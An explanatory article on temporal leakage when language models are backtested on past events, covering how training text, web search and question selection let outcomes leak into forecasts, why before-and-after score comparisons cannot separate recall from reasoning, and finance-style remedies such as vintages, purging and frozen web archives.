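# Temporal leakage when language models are tested on past events: telling reasoning from recall

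## What is temporal leakage, and what would count as reasoning?

Temporal leakage, also called lookahead bias in finance, happens when information from after the date of a forecast reaches the forecast. It can spoil any test on past events, and large language models are especially prone to it because they are trained on huge amounts of text written after the outcomes were known. If a model with training text up to 2025 correctly "predicts" the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, the answer may come from sound reasoning about American politics or simply from recall of the result.

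People run such tests anyway because the cleanest method, asking a forecaster about events that have not happened yet, requires waiting for the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can take months or years. A backtest gives a score at once because the tester picks past events with known outcomes and asks the model to forecast them as if from an earlier date.

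*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) tested Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 earnings calls (in which a company's managers discuss results with investors) from September to November 2019. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model the opening of each call and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. The prompt included the date of the call and an instruction to consider only information up to that date. Even so, 6.8% of the outputs contained the term "COVID-19", which nobody had coined at the time of the calls. Without the instruction, the share was 12.2%, so the instruction reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

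The model's output for the video-call company Zoom in Sarkar and Vafa's test shows why leakage can be hard to spot. It lists a webcam flaw that came to light in the summer of 2019, which the model could legitimately use, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which it could not have predicted from 2019 information. It also mentions competition as "more companies shift to remote work", which could come from leakage or from reasoning, since some companies were already doing that in 2019. Sarkar and Vafa looked for this subtler kind of leakage by counting words. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the risks for 2020, against 2.2% when they ran the same exercise a year earlier, with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. Adding "supply chain" to the list raised the figures to 26.6% and 19.7%, though some of the difference between the years could reflect the tariff disputes of 2019 rather than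 leakage.

In their other test, Sarkar and Vafa gave the model biographies of the top two candidates in 732 contested US House races between 2014 and 2022 and asked which was more likely to win. Researchers commonly treat very close races as unpredictable, but the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time even where the margin was only 0.5% to 2%. This is weaker evidence about the model's memory than it looks, because the biographies themselves could have given away the results. They came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and Sarkar and Vafa do not say whether the text predates each vote.

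Both tests depend on finding something that no forecaster could have got right at the time. Sarkar and Vafa write an outcome as the best forecast that the available information allows, plus an error that this information cannot predict. If a model's forecasts correlate with the error, the model must be using other information. A correct forecast demonstrates leakage if the event really was unpredictable, but an incorrect one does not rule leakage out.

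### Three dates

What a model could have read depends on the order of three dates. The *as-of date* is the date from which the model must forecast, using no later information. The *resolution date* is when the outcome becomes known. The *training cutoff* is when the model's training text should end. In the earnings-call test, the as-of date was the day of the call in autumn 2019, the risks played out during 2020, and the main body of Llama-2's training text ran to September 2022.

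| Order of the dates | What the training text can contain |
|---|---|
| Training cutoff, as-of date, resolution date | Nothing from after the as-of date |
| As-of date, training cutoff, resolution date | Some later news, but not the outcome |
| As-of date, resolution date, training cutoff | Later news and the outcome |

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, count questions in the middle row as clean because the outcome cannot be in the training text. But suppose the as-of date is June 2025, the training cutoff is January 2026 and the question resolves in March 2026. The model has been trained on seven months of news that a forecaster in June 2025 did not have, which is also leakage on a strict reading of the as-of date.

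### How an outcome gets into a forecast

A model can learn the answer to a test question from training data that doesn't contain the question. Zhang and Stadie describe the mechanism as a common cause: events after the as-of date settle the outcome and also lead people to write about them. Their example question asks whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A recession makes the answer "yes" and also produces thousands of articles about layoffs and falling output, from which a model can pick up the answer.

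This differs from the usual worry about benchmarks, that the test items appear in the training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with these models, treats training leakage in roughly that way, as overlap between the training data and the researcher's sample. Deleting the overlapping documents would not remove information about the recession from the rest of the training data.

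A model can read a document with hindsight even if it has never seen the document before and the document is from exactly the right date. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model whose training text stops in 2007 might class the article as optimistic, while one whose training text covers the crisis of 2008 might class it as negative. The hindsight comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned, rather than from the article.

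Zhang and Stadie distinguish *answer leakage*, where the model has memorised the outcome, from *evidence leakage*, where it has absorbed later information that correlates with the outcome. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, consider a model that reads a 2021 statement from the committee that sets US interest rates. The model may remember that inflation rose in 2022. Or it may remember no inflation figure but have learned from later commentary that shortages lasted longer than officials expected. The second case is harder to notice because the resulting forecast can look sensibly cautious, say 75% instead of 99%.

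Hindsight can enter even when all the text predates the as-of date, if someone selected the text later. Sarkar and Vafa imagine a training collection of old financial news that covers only firms still operating some years later. Small firms are more likely than large ones to close after a bad quarter, so the small firms left in the collection look better than small firms did overall. A model trained on this collection would overestimate small firms' prospects.

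Leakage can also come from outside the model's weights. Many forecasting systems search for news before they answer, and date filters on search engines let later pages through. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, isolated the effect of search by using 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested, so the weights could not contain the outcomes. Without search, at most 0.6% of the stated reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence, drew on information from after the as-of date. With date-filtered search, the figure was 17–19%.

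The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Someone assembling a backtest in 2025 keeps only questions that have already resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved "no". A forecaster that detects it is in a backtest can therefore deduce the answer without using any information about her health. By their count, at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024 had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting, as had at least 10% in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

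### Skill, recency and leakage

Forecasting studies usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model, using only information from before the as-of date, puts 60% on an event that then happens. This is its *honest forecast*, and it scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Now suppose leaked evidence raises the forecast to 80%. The score drops to (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The difference of 0.12 is the *inflation*, the amount by which leakage improves the backtest score.

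The forecast in this example moved only halfway to the truth, but its loss fell by three quarters. Zhang and Stadie show that this fraction is the same whatever the model would have forecast without leakage. Even weak recall of the outcome can therefore distort a score quite badly.

They split a backtest score into three parts. *Skill* is what the tester wants to measure. *Leakage* is the illegitimate part. *Recency* is legitimate knowledge that varies with how close a question lies to the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 should do better on a question about February 2026 than on one about November 2026, because its knowledge is more current. This advantage is legitimate, but it looks a lot like leakage because in both cases the model does better on older questions.

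Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could be in the training text. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd of human forecasters. An audit that relied only on this pattern would have wrongly concluded that those four models were recalling outcomes.

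Other evidence on the size of the recency effect is mixed. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated about 31,500 questions from daily news and found that performance on the true/false questions fell by about 22% on average between January 2020 and December 2024. Performance declined both before and after the models' cutoffs, so the earlier part of the decline probably mixes recency with leakage. The absolute scores are also somewhat suspect, because Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts in these questions that let even weak classifiers get over 80% of the true/false ones right. *FOReCAst* (2025), another forecasting benchmark, reports no clear improvement on questions near the cutoff. An evaluator therefore cannot subtract a standard amount for recency, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of backtest scores alone can separate the three parts.

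### What would count as reasoning

A persuasive written explanation does not settle whether a model reasoned, since a model can produce a good argument for an answer it remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues offer something more testable. Take the model under test and imagine a twin that comes from the same training procedure, minus all text from after the as-of date. Give both the same question. If I_t is the information available at the as-of date t, and I_all is everything in the real model's training text, the comparison is between

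p = forecast of the model trained on I_all, and

p* = forecast of the same model trained on I_t alone.

Here p* is the honest forecast, and any gap between p and p* is lookahead bias. So a forecast counts as reasoned rather than recalled if it would have been much the same without any text from after the as-of date in the training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues require the two forecasts to be identical, which works in their theory because they assume that training has no randomness. In practice, two training runs on the same text can differ a little, so "much the same" is the more usable standard.

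Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether a human analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Later events make no difference when the task is only to pull the names of companies out of a document. But knowing about them could change how the analyst judges the document's sentiment or which of the risks in it are important.

The idea of comparing models trained with and without a given text predates this debate. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation of a document as the difference in average performance on it between models trained with it and models trained without it. Testing for temporal leakage this way requires removing much more text, because removing one article about a recession changes little when thousands of others remain.

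The definition has three difficulties. Nobody can un-train a released model, so p* has to be estimated for the models people most want to test. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) faces the same obstacle with single training examples and estimates average effects instead. Deleting later text also removes more than outcomes. Sarkar and Vafa note that it can remove useful information about language itself. A twin whose training text stops in 1995 might therefore forecast badly because it had too little text to learn from, and the gap between p and p* would then overstate recall. Finally, agreement between the twins doesn't measure forecast quality, since a model that answers 50% to every question passes perfectly.

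The definition rightly allows a model to use memory. An economist forecasting a recession relies on what they remember of earlier ones, and a model has to do the same. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four recent models on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question that was still open, they found the ten most similar resolved questions and graded how well the model remembered those. Forecasts tended to be closer to the market's price when the model remembered the similar events better. The models could not have been remembering the answers, because the questions were still open. This is only a correlation, since good training coverage could improve both recall and forecasts, and closeness to the market's price is a proxy for accuracy.

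General expectations are legitimate too, and they can be informative. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. A model trained only on text up to 2011 ranked strong quarters above weak ones about 60% of the time for 2012 to 2024, compared with 50% for blind guessing. It could not have known those outcomes, so beating chance does not prove recall.

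Zhang, Chen and Stadie check which facts a model uses by breaking its written explanation into single claims, finding the earliest date the public could have known each one, and flagging any that fall after the as-of date. In the Zoom output, this would flag COVID-19 but not the webcam flaw. It probably wouldn't flag remote work either, since the trend was public in 2019, even if the model only mentioned it because of what came later. The procedure can therefore miss hindsight about which old facts turned out to matter.

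### The shortage of clean questions

Testing only on events after the training cutoff would avoid these problems, but the newest models have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest such events. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives the model's release date as June 9, 2026, a little over four months after its cutoff. A quarterly economic series gains one or two new figures in that time.

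Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after a model's stated cutoff, because its training data may include later material. They also note that developers have been moving cutoffs closer to release dates. Question sets therefore age quickly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that any fixed set loses value once people adopt models with later cutoffs. For example, there are now more than three years of clean questions for Claude Opus 3, but few people still need to know how well it forecasts.

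## Why can test scores alone not separate recall from reasoning?

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the tester concludes that it was remembering outcomes. The check is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internals. But scores can drop at the cutoff even if the model remembered nothing, and they can stay level even if it remembered a lot.

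### The check at work in Look-Ahead-Bench

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) applied the check to stock trading. Language models managed a simulated portfolio of five technology stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla) through AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program that prompts a model to act as several analysts and then set the portfolio's weights each month. The three standard models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with a training cutoff in December 2023, and DeepSeek 3.2, with a cutoff in July 2024. They traded over one period covered by their training text, April to September 2021, and a later one, July to December 2024, that fell after their cutoffs, although DeepSeek's training text may include a few weeks of it.

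Buying the five stocks and holding them earned about the same in both periods, 25.3% and 24.8%. Benhenda subtracts this buy-and-hold return from each model's return to get its *alpha*, the extra return from the model's trading decisions. Benhenda treats a fall in alpha between the periods as a sign of lookahead bias. The comparison group contains simple trading rules, which have no memory, and the Pitinf models. These are a commercial family with a stated cutoff of January 2020, before both periods.

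| Trader | Alpha in 2021 (points) | Alpha in 2024 (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

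All three standard models beat the market by a wide margin in 2021 and roughly matched it in 2024. Recall of 2021 is a plausible explanation, but alpha also fell by 10.3 points for random trading and rose by 9.9 for the moving-average rule, so the two periods must have differed in ways that the similar buy-and-hold returns don't show. The models' alpha fell more than that of any memoryless rule, but with five stocks and one six-month period from each year, it's hard to say how much of the difference is luck.

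Stale knowledge could also have contributed. When the models traded in 2021, their training text covered the period up to each trading date. In 2024, Llama's knowledge was half a year old in July and a year old by December. Llama might therefore have traded worse in 2024 even if it had remembered no outcomes.

Pitinf-Small's steady results provide only a weak contrast because it stayed within 0.3 points of buy-and-hold in both periods, so it had no advantage to lose. Pitinf-Large is better evidence because it had an advantage over buy-and-hold and kept it. Benhenda also suggests that larger models decline more because they memorise more, but the larger Llama's performance fell slightly less than the smaller one's.

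### One measurement and two unknowns

Zhang and Stadie prove that this ambiguity affects every before-and-after comparison, whatever the benchmark. They consider a model with fixed weights and no search tool. Its *honest loss* is the average loss it would have if it used only legitimate information. Then:

before the cutoff: observed loss = honest loss − leakage

after the cutoff: observed loss = honest loss

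The second line has no leakage term because the model cannot have read about an outcome that came after its training text ended. In the first line, the tester sees only the left-hand side. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the quantity that the usual check measures:

loss after − loss before = (honest loss after − honest loss before) + leakage

Treating the whole gap as leakage means assuming that the term in brackets is zero. Recency can make it positive, and a change in question difficulty can raise or lower it.

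Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.16 on questions from after it. These scores are consistent with different amounts of leakage, depending on what the model would have scored on the older questions without it. If it would have scored 0.16, leakage accounts for the full gap of 0.06. If it would have scored 0.10, because its knowledge of that period was fresher, there was no leakage. If it would have scored 0.20, because the older questions were harder, leakage was 0.10.

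A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the honest loss before the cutoff could lie anywhere from 0.10 to 1, and the inflation anywhere from 0 to 0.90. In general, the inflation can take any value between

0 and 1 − (average observed loss before the cutoff).

Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this interval, from the observed loss to 1, fits the data. The tester would see exactly the same scores if the honest loss were the observed loss plus t times the distance from there to 1, for any t between 0 and 1. Moving t from 0 to 1 covers the whole interval. The proof assumes only that leakage is zero after the cutoff and never worsens the average score before it. The honest loss can vary over time in any way.

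The top of the interval is unrealistic, since an honest loss of 1 would require the model to be certain and wrong on every question. A tester might reasonably cap the honest loss at 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. In the example, this narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.15. But the tester cannot confirm from the scores that the honest model would stay under the cap, and an overconfident model can do worse than 0.25. With or without the cap, the bottom of the interval is zero, so the scores alone can never establish that any leakage occurred. Sarkar and Vafa's COVID-19 test avoids this problem only by adding the outside judgement that nobody could have predicted the pandemic in autumn 2019.

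Adding more questions measures the observed loss more precisely but doesn't show how much leakage lowered it. With 100,000 questions, the tester in the example would know that the observed loss was 0.100 rather than roughly 0.10, but the interval would still run from 0 to 0.900. The same argument applies to any score with a fixed worst value. If a model gets 90% of yes/no questions right before its cutoff, leakage could account for anywhere from none to all of those 90 points.

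### Five models that could not have remembered

The five-model test from the previous section shows how large the problem is. Zhang and Stadie took questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, along with the crowd's forecast at the time. They tested GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024), Gemini 3.1 Pro (January 2025), Kimi K2.6 (April 2025), GPT-5.5 (December 2025) and MiniMax-M3 (January 2026). The 30-day margin after each cutoff left 332 to 767 questions per model.

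Each model's score was the crowd's Brier score minus its own, so a positive score meant the model beat the crowd. Each model's questions were split at their median resolution date, as if that date were a training cutoff, and its scores on the earlier and later halves were compared.

Four models failed, with statistically significant gaps of +0.044 to +0.061. The largest gap is about what a forecaster gains by raising a forecast from 60% to 69% for an event that then happens. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of +0.017.

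MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, so its questions ran only from March to July 2026, and this shorter period seems to be why it passed. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that window, the gaps shrank to between +0.001 and +0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5 fell from +0.061 to +0.008, and MiniMax-M3 now had the largest gap of the five. Smaller samples make significance harder to reach, but the estimates also fell.

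Zhang and Stadie also take the fact that the gaps shrink in the shorter window as evidence that the developers' stated cutoffs are right. This is less convincing, because if GPT-5.5's training text really ran into February 2026, the shorter window would have excluded the questions it had seen, and its gap would also have shrunk. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if errors of this kind explained the gaps of four models from three developers.

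Some of the gap could also be leakage, if the as-of date is read strictly. ForecastBench froze the crowd's forecast before each question resolved. If a model's cutoff came after the freeze, its training data could have included news that the crowd had not seen, though using that news would still not be recall of an outcome.

### Why level scores don't clear a model

By the same equation, equal scores before and after a model's cutoff don't show that it is free of leakage. Suppose its loss is 0.15 in both periods. Two explanations fit these scores equally well. The loss without leakage may have been 0.15 throughout. Or the backtest may have covered a turbulent year in which the loss would have been 0.21 without leakage, and leakage lowered it by 0.06.

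The wording of test questions can also hide leakage. *Test of Time* (Terry Jingchen Zhang et al., 2026), as cited by Zhang and Stadie, found no drop in scores after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written or reworded, even though the tested models had seen the material. Zhang and Stadie explain this by saying that rewording makes a model rely less on what it remembers. That would reduce the inflation on those questions, but the flat scores don't show whether any remained.

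This also means that Pitinf-Large's steady returns in Look-Ahead-Bench cannot confirm that its training data ends in January 2020. The model did about as well in 2024 as in 2021, which is what a model that really had that cutoff might do.

### A separate argument about single forecasts

Lopez-Lira and colleagues reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion, but they start from a single answer instead of an average score. They ask what the model's twin, trained only on text from before the as-of date, would have answered, given what the real model answered.

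The proof uses two imagined worlds in which the same model answers "recession" to a question posed as of 2007. In one world the twin would also have answered "recession", and in the other it would have answered "no recession". Because nobody has the twin, the tester cannot tell the two worlds apart. The same construction works for any pair of answers, so the honest answer could be any of the possible ones. Asking the model again with different prompts does not help, even if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier replies.

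Wrong forecasts are as hard to interpret as right ones. A model that fails to predict the 2008 crisis may have reasoned only from what people knew in 2007, or it may be imitating forecasts it recalls from that year. A tester who treats mistakes as evidence that a model isn't using recall could be rewarding this imitation.

The result is strong partly because it assumes little about how the twin's answers relate to the real model's. Lopez-Lira and colleagues allow the answers to be unrelated, although the two models share a design, a training procedure and all the text from before the as-of date. Someone who assumed that the two models usually agree on obscure questions, for example, could learn something from the real model's answers to those questions. The proof shows that the answers alone cannot justify such an assumption.

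Lopez-Lira and colleagues also criticise a common way of using the before-and-after check. Researchers often present a large backtest as their main result and add a small sample from after the cutoff as a robustness check. If accuracy is similar in both, they conclude that memorisation was not a problem. But when the later sample is small, the uncertainty in the comparison is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n),

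where p is the accuracy after the cutoff and n is the number of questions there. With 60% accuracy on 50 questions, this standard error is about 7 percentage points. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would then miss a true gap of ten points more than half the time. With 500 questions it would almost never miss one.

The two papers differ on what those 500 questions would establish. For Lopez-Lira and colleagues, a large enough sample solves the problem because any true gap becomes detectable, and they define the gap as memorisation. Their model leaves out recency, so a forecaster with no memory of the outcomes would be equally accurate before and after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie allow such a forecaster's accuracy to change over time, so a large sample would show that there is a gap but not what caused it.

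The five-model test supports Zhang and Stadie on this point, since a few hundred questions per model were enough to detect gaps unrelated to remembered outcomes. Both papers accept that scores on questions from after the cutoff measure forecasting in that later period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say these questions should be the main analysis if there are enough of them to be informative. Zhang and Stadie are more hopeful that pre-cutoff scores can also be used, provided the tester can compare them with an outside reference, such as a model known to be free of leakage.

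### How much partial recall is worth

Leakage also varies a lot from question to question, and Zhang and Stadie offer a simple model of how. They treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w measures how far the model's memory pulls it towards the truth. At w = 0 the memory has no effect, and at w = 1 the model simply reports the outcome. Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives the error that remains:

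forecast − outcome = (1 − w) × (honest forecast − outcome)

The Brier score squares this error. If b0 is the honest loss on the question, the leaked loss is (1 − w)² b0, and the saving is

b0 − (1 − w)² b0 = b0 w(2 − w).

If an event happened, its outcome is 1, and an honest forecast of 0.3 gives an honest loss b0 of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

| w | Forecast | Loss | Saving | Share of the full saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
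| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 0.093 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 0.368 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.490 | 100% |

The row for w = 0.5 matches the earlier example of a forecast that moves halfway to the truth, and its forecast of 65% does not look like a recited answer. Even at w = 0.3, the model gets half the benefit of perfect memory with a forecast close to a coin flip. Partial recall helps this much because the Brier score squares errors, so the first steps towards the truth reduce the score the most. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, such as writing a working program, half the recall brings only half the benefit. If the model would succeed with probability p0 without recall and reproduces a remembered solution with probability w, the gain is w(1 − p0).

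The earlier proofs still apply to this formula, because the tester knows neither w nor the honest forecast. A forecast of 65% on an event that happened could come from an honest forecast of 65% with no recall, 50% with w = 0.3, or 30% with w = 0.5.

It also assumes that recalled information never misleads. Any forecast between the honest one and the outcome fits the formula for some w between 0 and 1, but a forecast that memory has pushed away from the outcome does not. Suppose the as-of date is mid-2022, the question is whether a recession will begin by the end of 2023, and none does. A model trained on a lot of gloomy commentary from early 2023 might put the chance of a recession higher than an honest forecaster would, and the leaked information would then worsen its score. If helpful and misleading leakage occur in the same backtest, their effects can partly cancel in the average score.

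When the assumption holds, the formula implies that leakage matters most on questions whose outcomes were surprising and heavily covered in the training text. There is little to gain if the outcome was unsurprising, because b0 is small, and w is small if coverage was light, because the model has little to recall. Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting outcomes in a model's training text. They found that the gains were concentrated on harder questions, but the gains on the hardest ones were smaller than the formula predicted.

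The share of outcomes that a model remembers is therefore a poor guide to how much recall inflates its score. Suppose a model perfectly remembers ten outcomes in a 100-question backtest. If it would have given those outcomes a 95% probability without recall, remembering them improves its average Brier score by 0.00025. If they were upsets that it would have given 30%, the improvement is 0.049, almost 200 times as much. An auditor who has time to examine only a few questions should start with the famous surprises.

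## How do pseudo-out-of-sample tests carry over from finance?

Since testers can't tell from scores alone how much a model recalled, many try to keep later information out of the test. Economists and financial researchers have done this for decades with *pseudo-out-of-sample tests*, which step through past dates and let the forecaster use only the information available at each one. They developed these tests for statistical models that contain no information beyond the data they are given, but a language model has usually been trained on text about the test period before the test starts.

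### Windows, vintages and purging

Suppose an economist wants to know how well a regression would have forecast US growth in each quarter from 2000 to 2020. She fits it to data from 1960 to 1999, forecasts the first quarter of 2000, adds that quarter's actual data, refits the regression and forecasts the next quarter. Economists call this an *expanding window* because the data set grows at each step. With a *rolling window*, she would also drop the oldest quarter each time, which gives up some data but lets the regression adapt faster when the economy changes.

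A test that uses only earlier quarters can still let in later information, because statistical agencies revise their figures. The growth rate for early 2000 in today's databases may differ from the one that forecasters saw that spring. The remedy is to use a *vintage*, a copy of the data as it stood on a given date. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of vintages for the US economy, one for each quarter from late 1965.

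Diebold and Rudebusch had shown ten years earlier, in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), how much vintages can matter. The index combines several series that tend to turn before the wider economy does. The revised index helped to predict industrial output, but the figures available at the time helped much less. In some of the revisions, the compilers had used hindsight to change the index's components and weights.

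Company accounts raise the same problem. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest using those databases would give a simulated trader in 2000 the revised earnings before Enron had released them.

Leakage can also come from a training example whose outcome lies partly in the test period. López de Prado, in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018), deals with this by *purging*, which means deleting such examples from the training data. Suppose a model predicts at the end of each month whether a share price will fall over the next three months. The tester wants a forecast as of the end of June and has three recent training examples:

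| Date of example | Months that decide its label | Label known by the end of June? |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | April to June | Yes, so keep it |
| End of April | May to July | No, so purge it |
| End of May | June to August | No, so purge it |

Suppose the price is steady until the end of June, drops by a fifth in July and then stays level. The April and May examples are both labeled "fall" because of the July drop. Conditions at the end of May were probably much like those at the end of June, so a model trained on the May example would tend to predict a fall from June too. That prediction would be right, but only because the May label contained information from July.

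López de Prado's other rule, the *embargo*, applies when a model is also trained on data from after the test period. This happens in cross-validation, which splits the data into blocks and tests on each block in turn after training on the rest. Data from just after the test block can contain information from it, for example in a moving average. An embargo drops a short stretch of data after the block from the training set, and López de Prado suggests that about 1% of the sample is often enough.

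### Refitting leaves the weights unchanged

Researchers often use a language model as one part of a larger forecasting system. The model might score the tone of each day's headlines, for instance, while a regression turns the scores into forecasts of returns. The forecast at date t is then

forecast_t = f(x_t; β_t, θ),

where x_t is the news up to that date, β_t stands for the regression's coefficients and θ for the language model's weights. Refitting at each date updates β_t but leaves θ as it was. If the model's training text ends in 2025, a forecast as of 2010 combines news and coefficients from 2010 with weights from 2025.

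In López de Prado's terms, the language model's training data overlap with every outcome in the test and have not been purged. A 1% embargo would not help, because people keep writing about a recession for decades. A full purge would require retraining the model without the later text, as the makers of point-in-time models do.

The overlap can also arise on a small scale when developers train a model on forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to forecast the winners of the earlier primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but they note that the model then learns to forecast only over short horizons.

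*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents built on language models. Only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically. Even in those 50, the split alone restricts only the data that the researchers handle, so it doesn't show whether the language model had already been trained on text about the test period.

### Search that returns later text

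The window controls what goes into the prompt, but that control gets difficult once the model can search the web. The usual approach is to set the search engine's date filter to the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They fetched about 100 pages per question, using the question's opening date as the cutoff. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

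Google returned at least one page with major leakage (a grade of 3 or 4) for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because the grader agreed exactly with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

El Lahib and colleagues traced the leaks to several causes. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others had new material around an old text, such as a 2016 article with a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The dates given on pages were unreliable. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions could also leak information, as when a timeline of conflict between the US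 and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war.

To measure how much the leaks helped, they gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages graded 3 or 4. This difference overstates the inflation in a typical backtest because every question had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally surround them.

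A tester can delete pages that mention later events, but the order of the remaining search results can still reflect those events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Deleting pages may also make the model's score too high. An article might have misled a forecaster before an editor updated it, and if the tester removes the updated version, the model doesn't see the misleading original either.

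A filter that has access to the outcome can also leak the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) criticises an earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, for this. Its filter was given the correct answer and withheld a forecast of award nominations, apparently because the forecast was right. Someone had published that forecast two days before the announcement, so a person forecasting at the time could have read it. Such filters can push the evidence away from the truth and make a model look worse than it is.

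### Questions that reveal their answers

Questions can give away their outcomes even when the search results are clean. Paleka and colleagues describe this problem in questions that could have resolved only one way by the time of the test, such as the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, and in questions written after the event from news reports. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a question based on a report tends to have the answer "yes" and may include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Their example is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

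Writers of such questions sometimes add altered versions with the opposite answer. This balances the yes and no answers but leaves the odd details in place. News also underrepresents companies that have closed, much like the collection of old news that Sarkar and Vafa imagined. A backtest built from news would therefore rarely include a question about the late-2025 revenue of a firm that shut down early that year, which was zero.

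Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Wang and colleagues try to prevent hindsight earlier, when choosing questions. For regular events such as economic releases, they take the schedule from calendars published before the as-of date and set the threshold by a fixed rule. One question, posed as of July 1, 2026, asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. Specifying first estimates also makes clear which vintage of the data counts. However, they acknowledge that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions in their first release.

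### Frozen copies of the web

Web pages saved before the as-of date can't change after it. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) give a model tens of thousands of saved pages for each question, which it searches as if they were the live web. They report results comparable to those of forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) also found that agents using saved pages did about as well as agents on the live web, although their 89 tasks tested research rather than forecasting.

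A frozen collection also lets testers repeat an experiment exactly. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used a second edition with 1,417 questions, asked in October 2025 and resolved by December, and about 10,100 pages per question. The researchers could detect differences between forecasters as small as 0.004 in Brier score.

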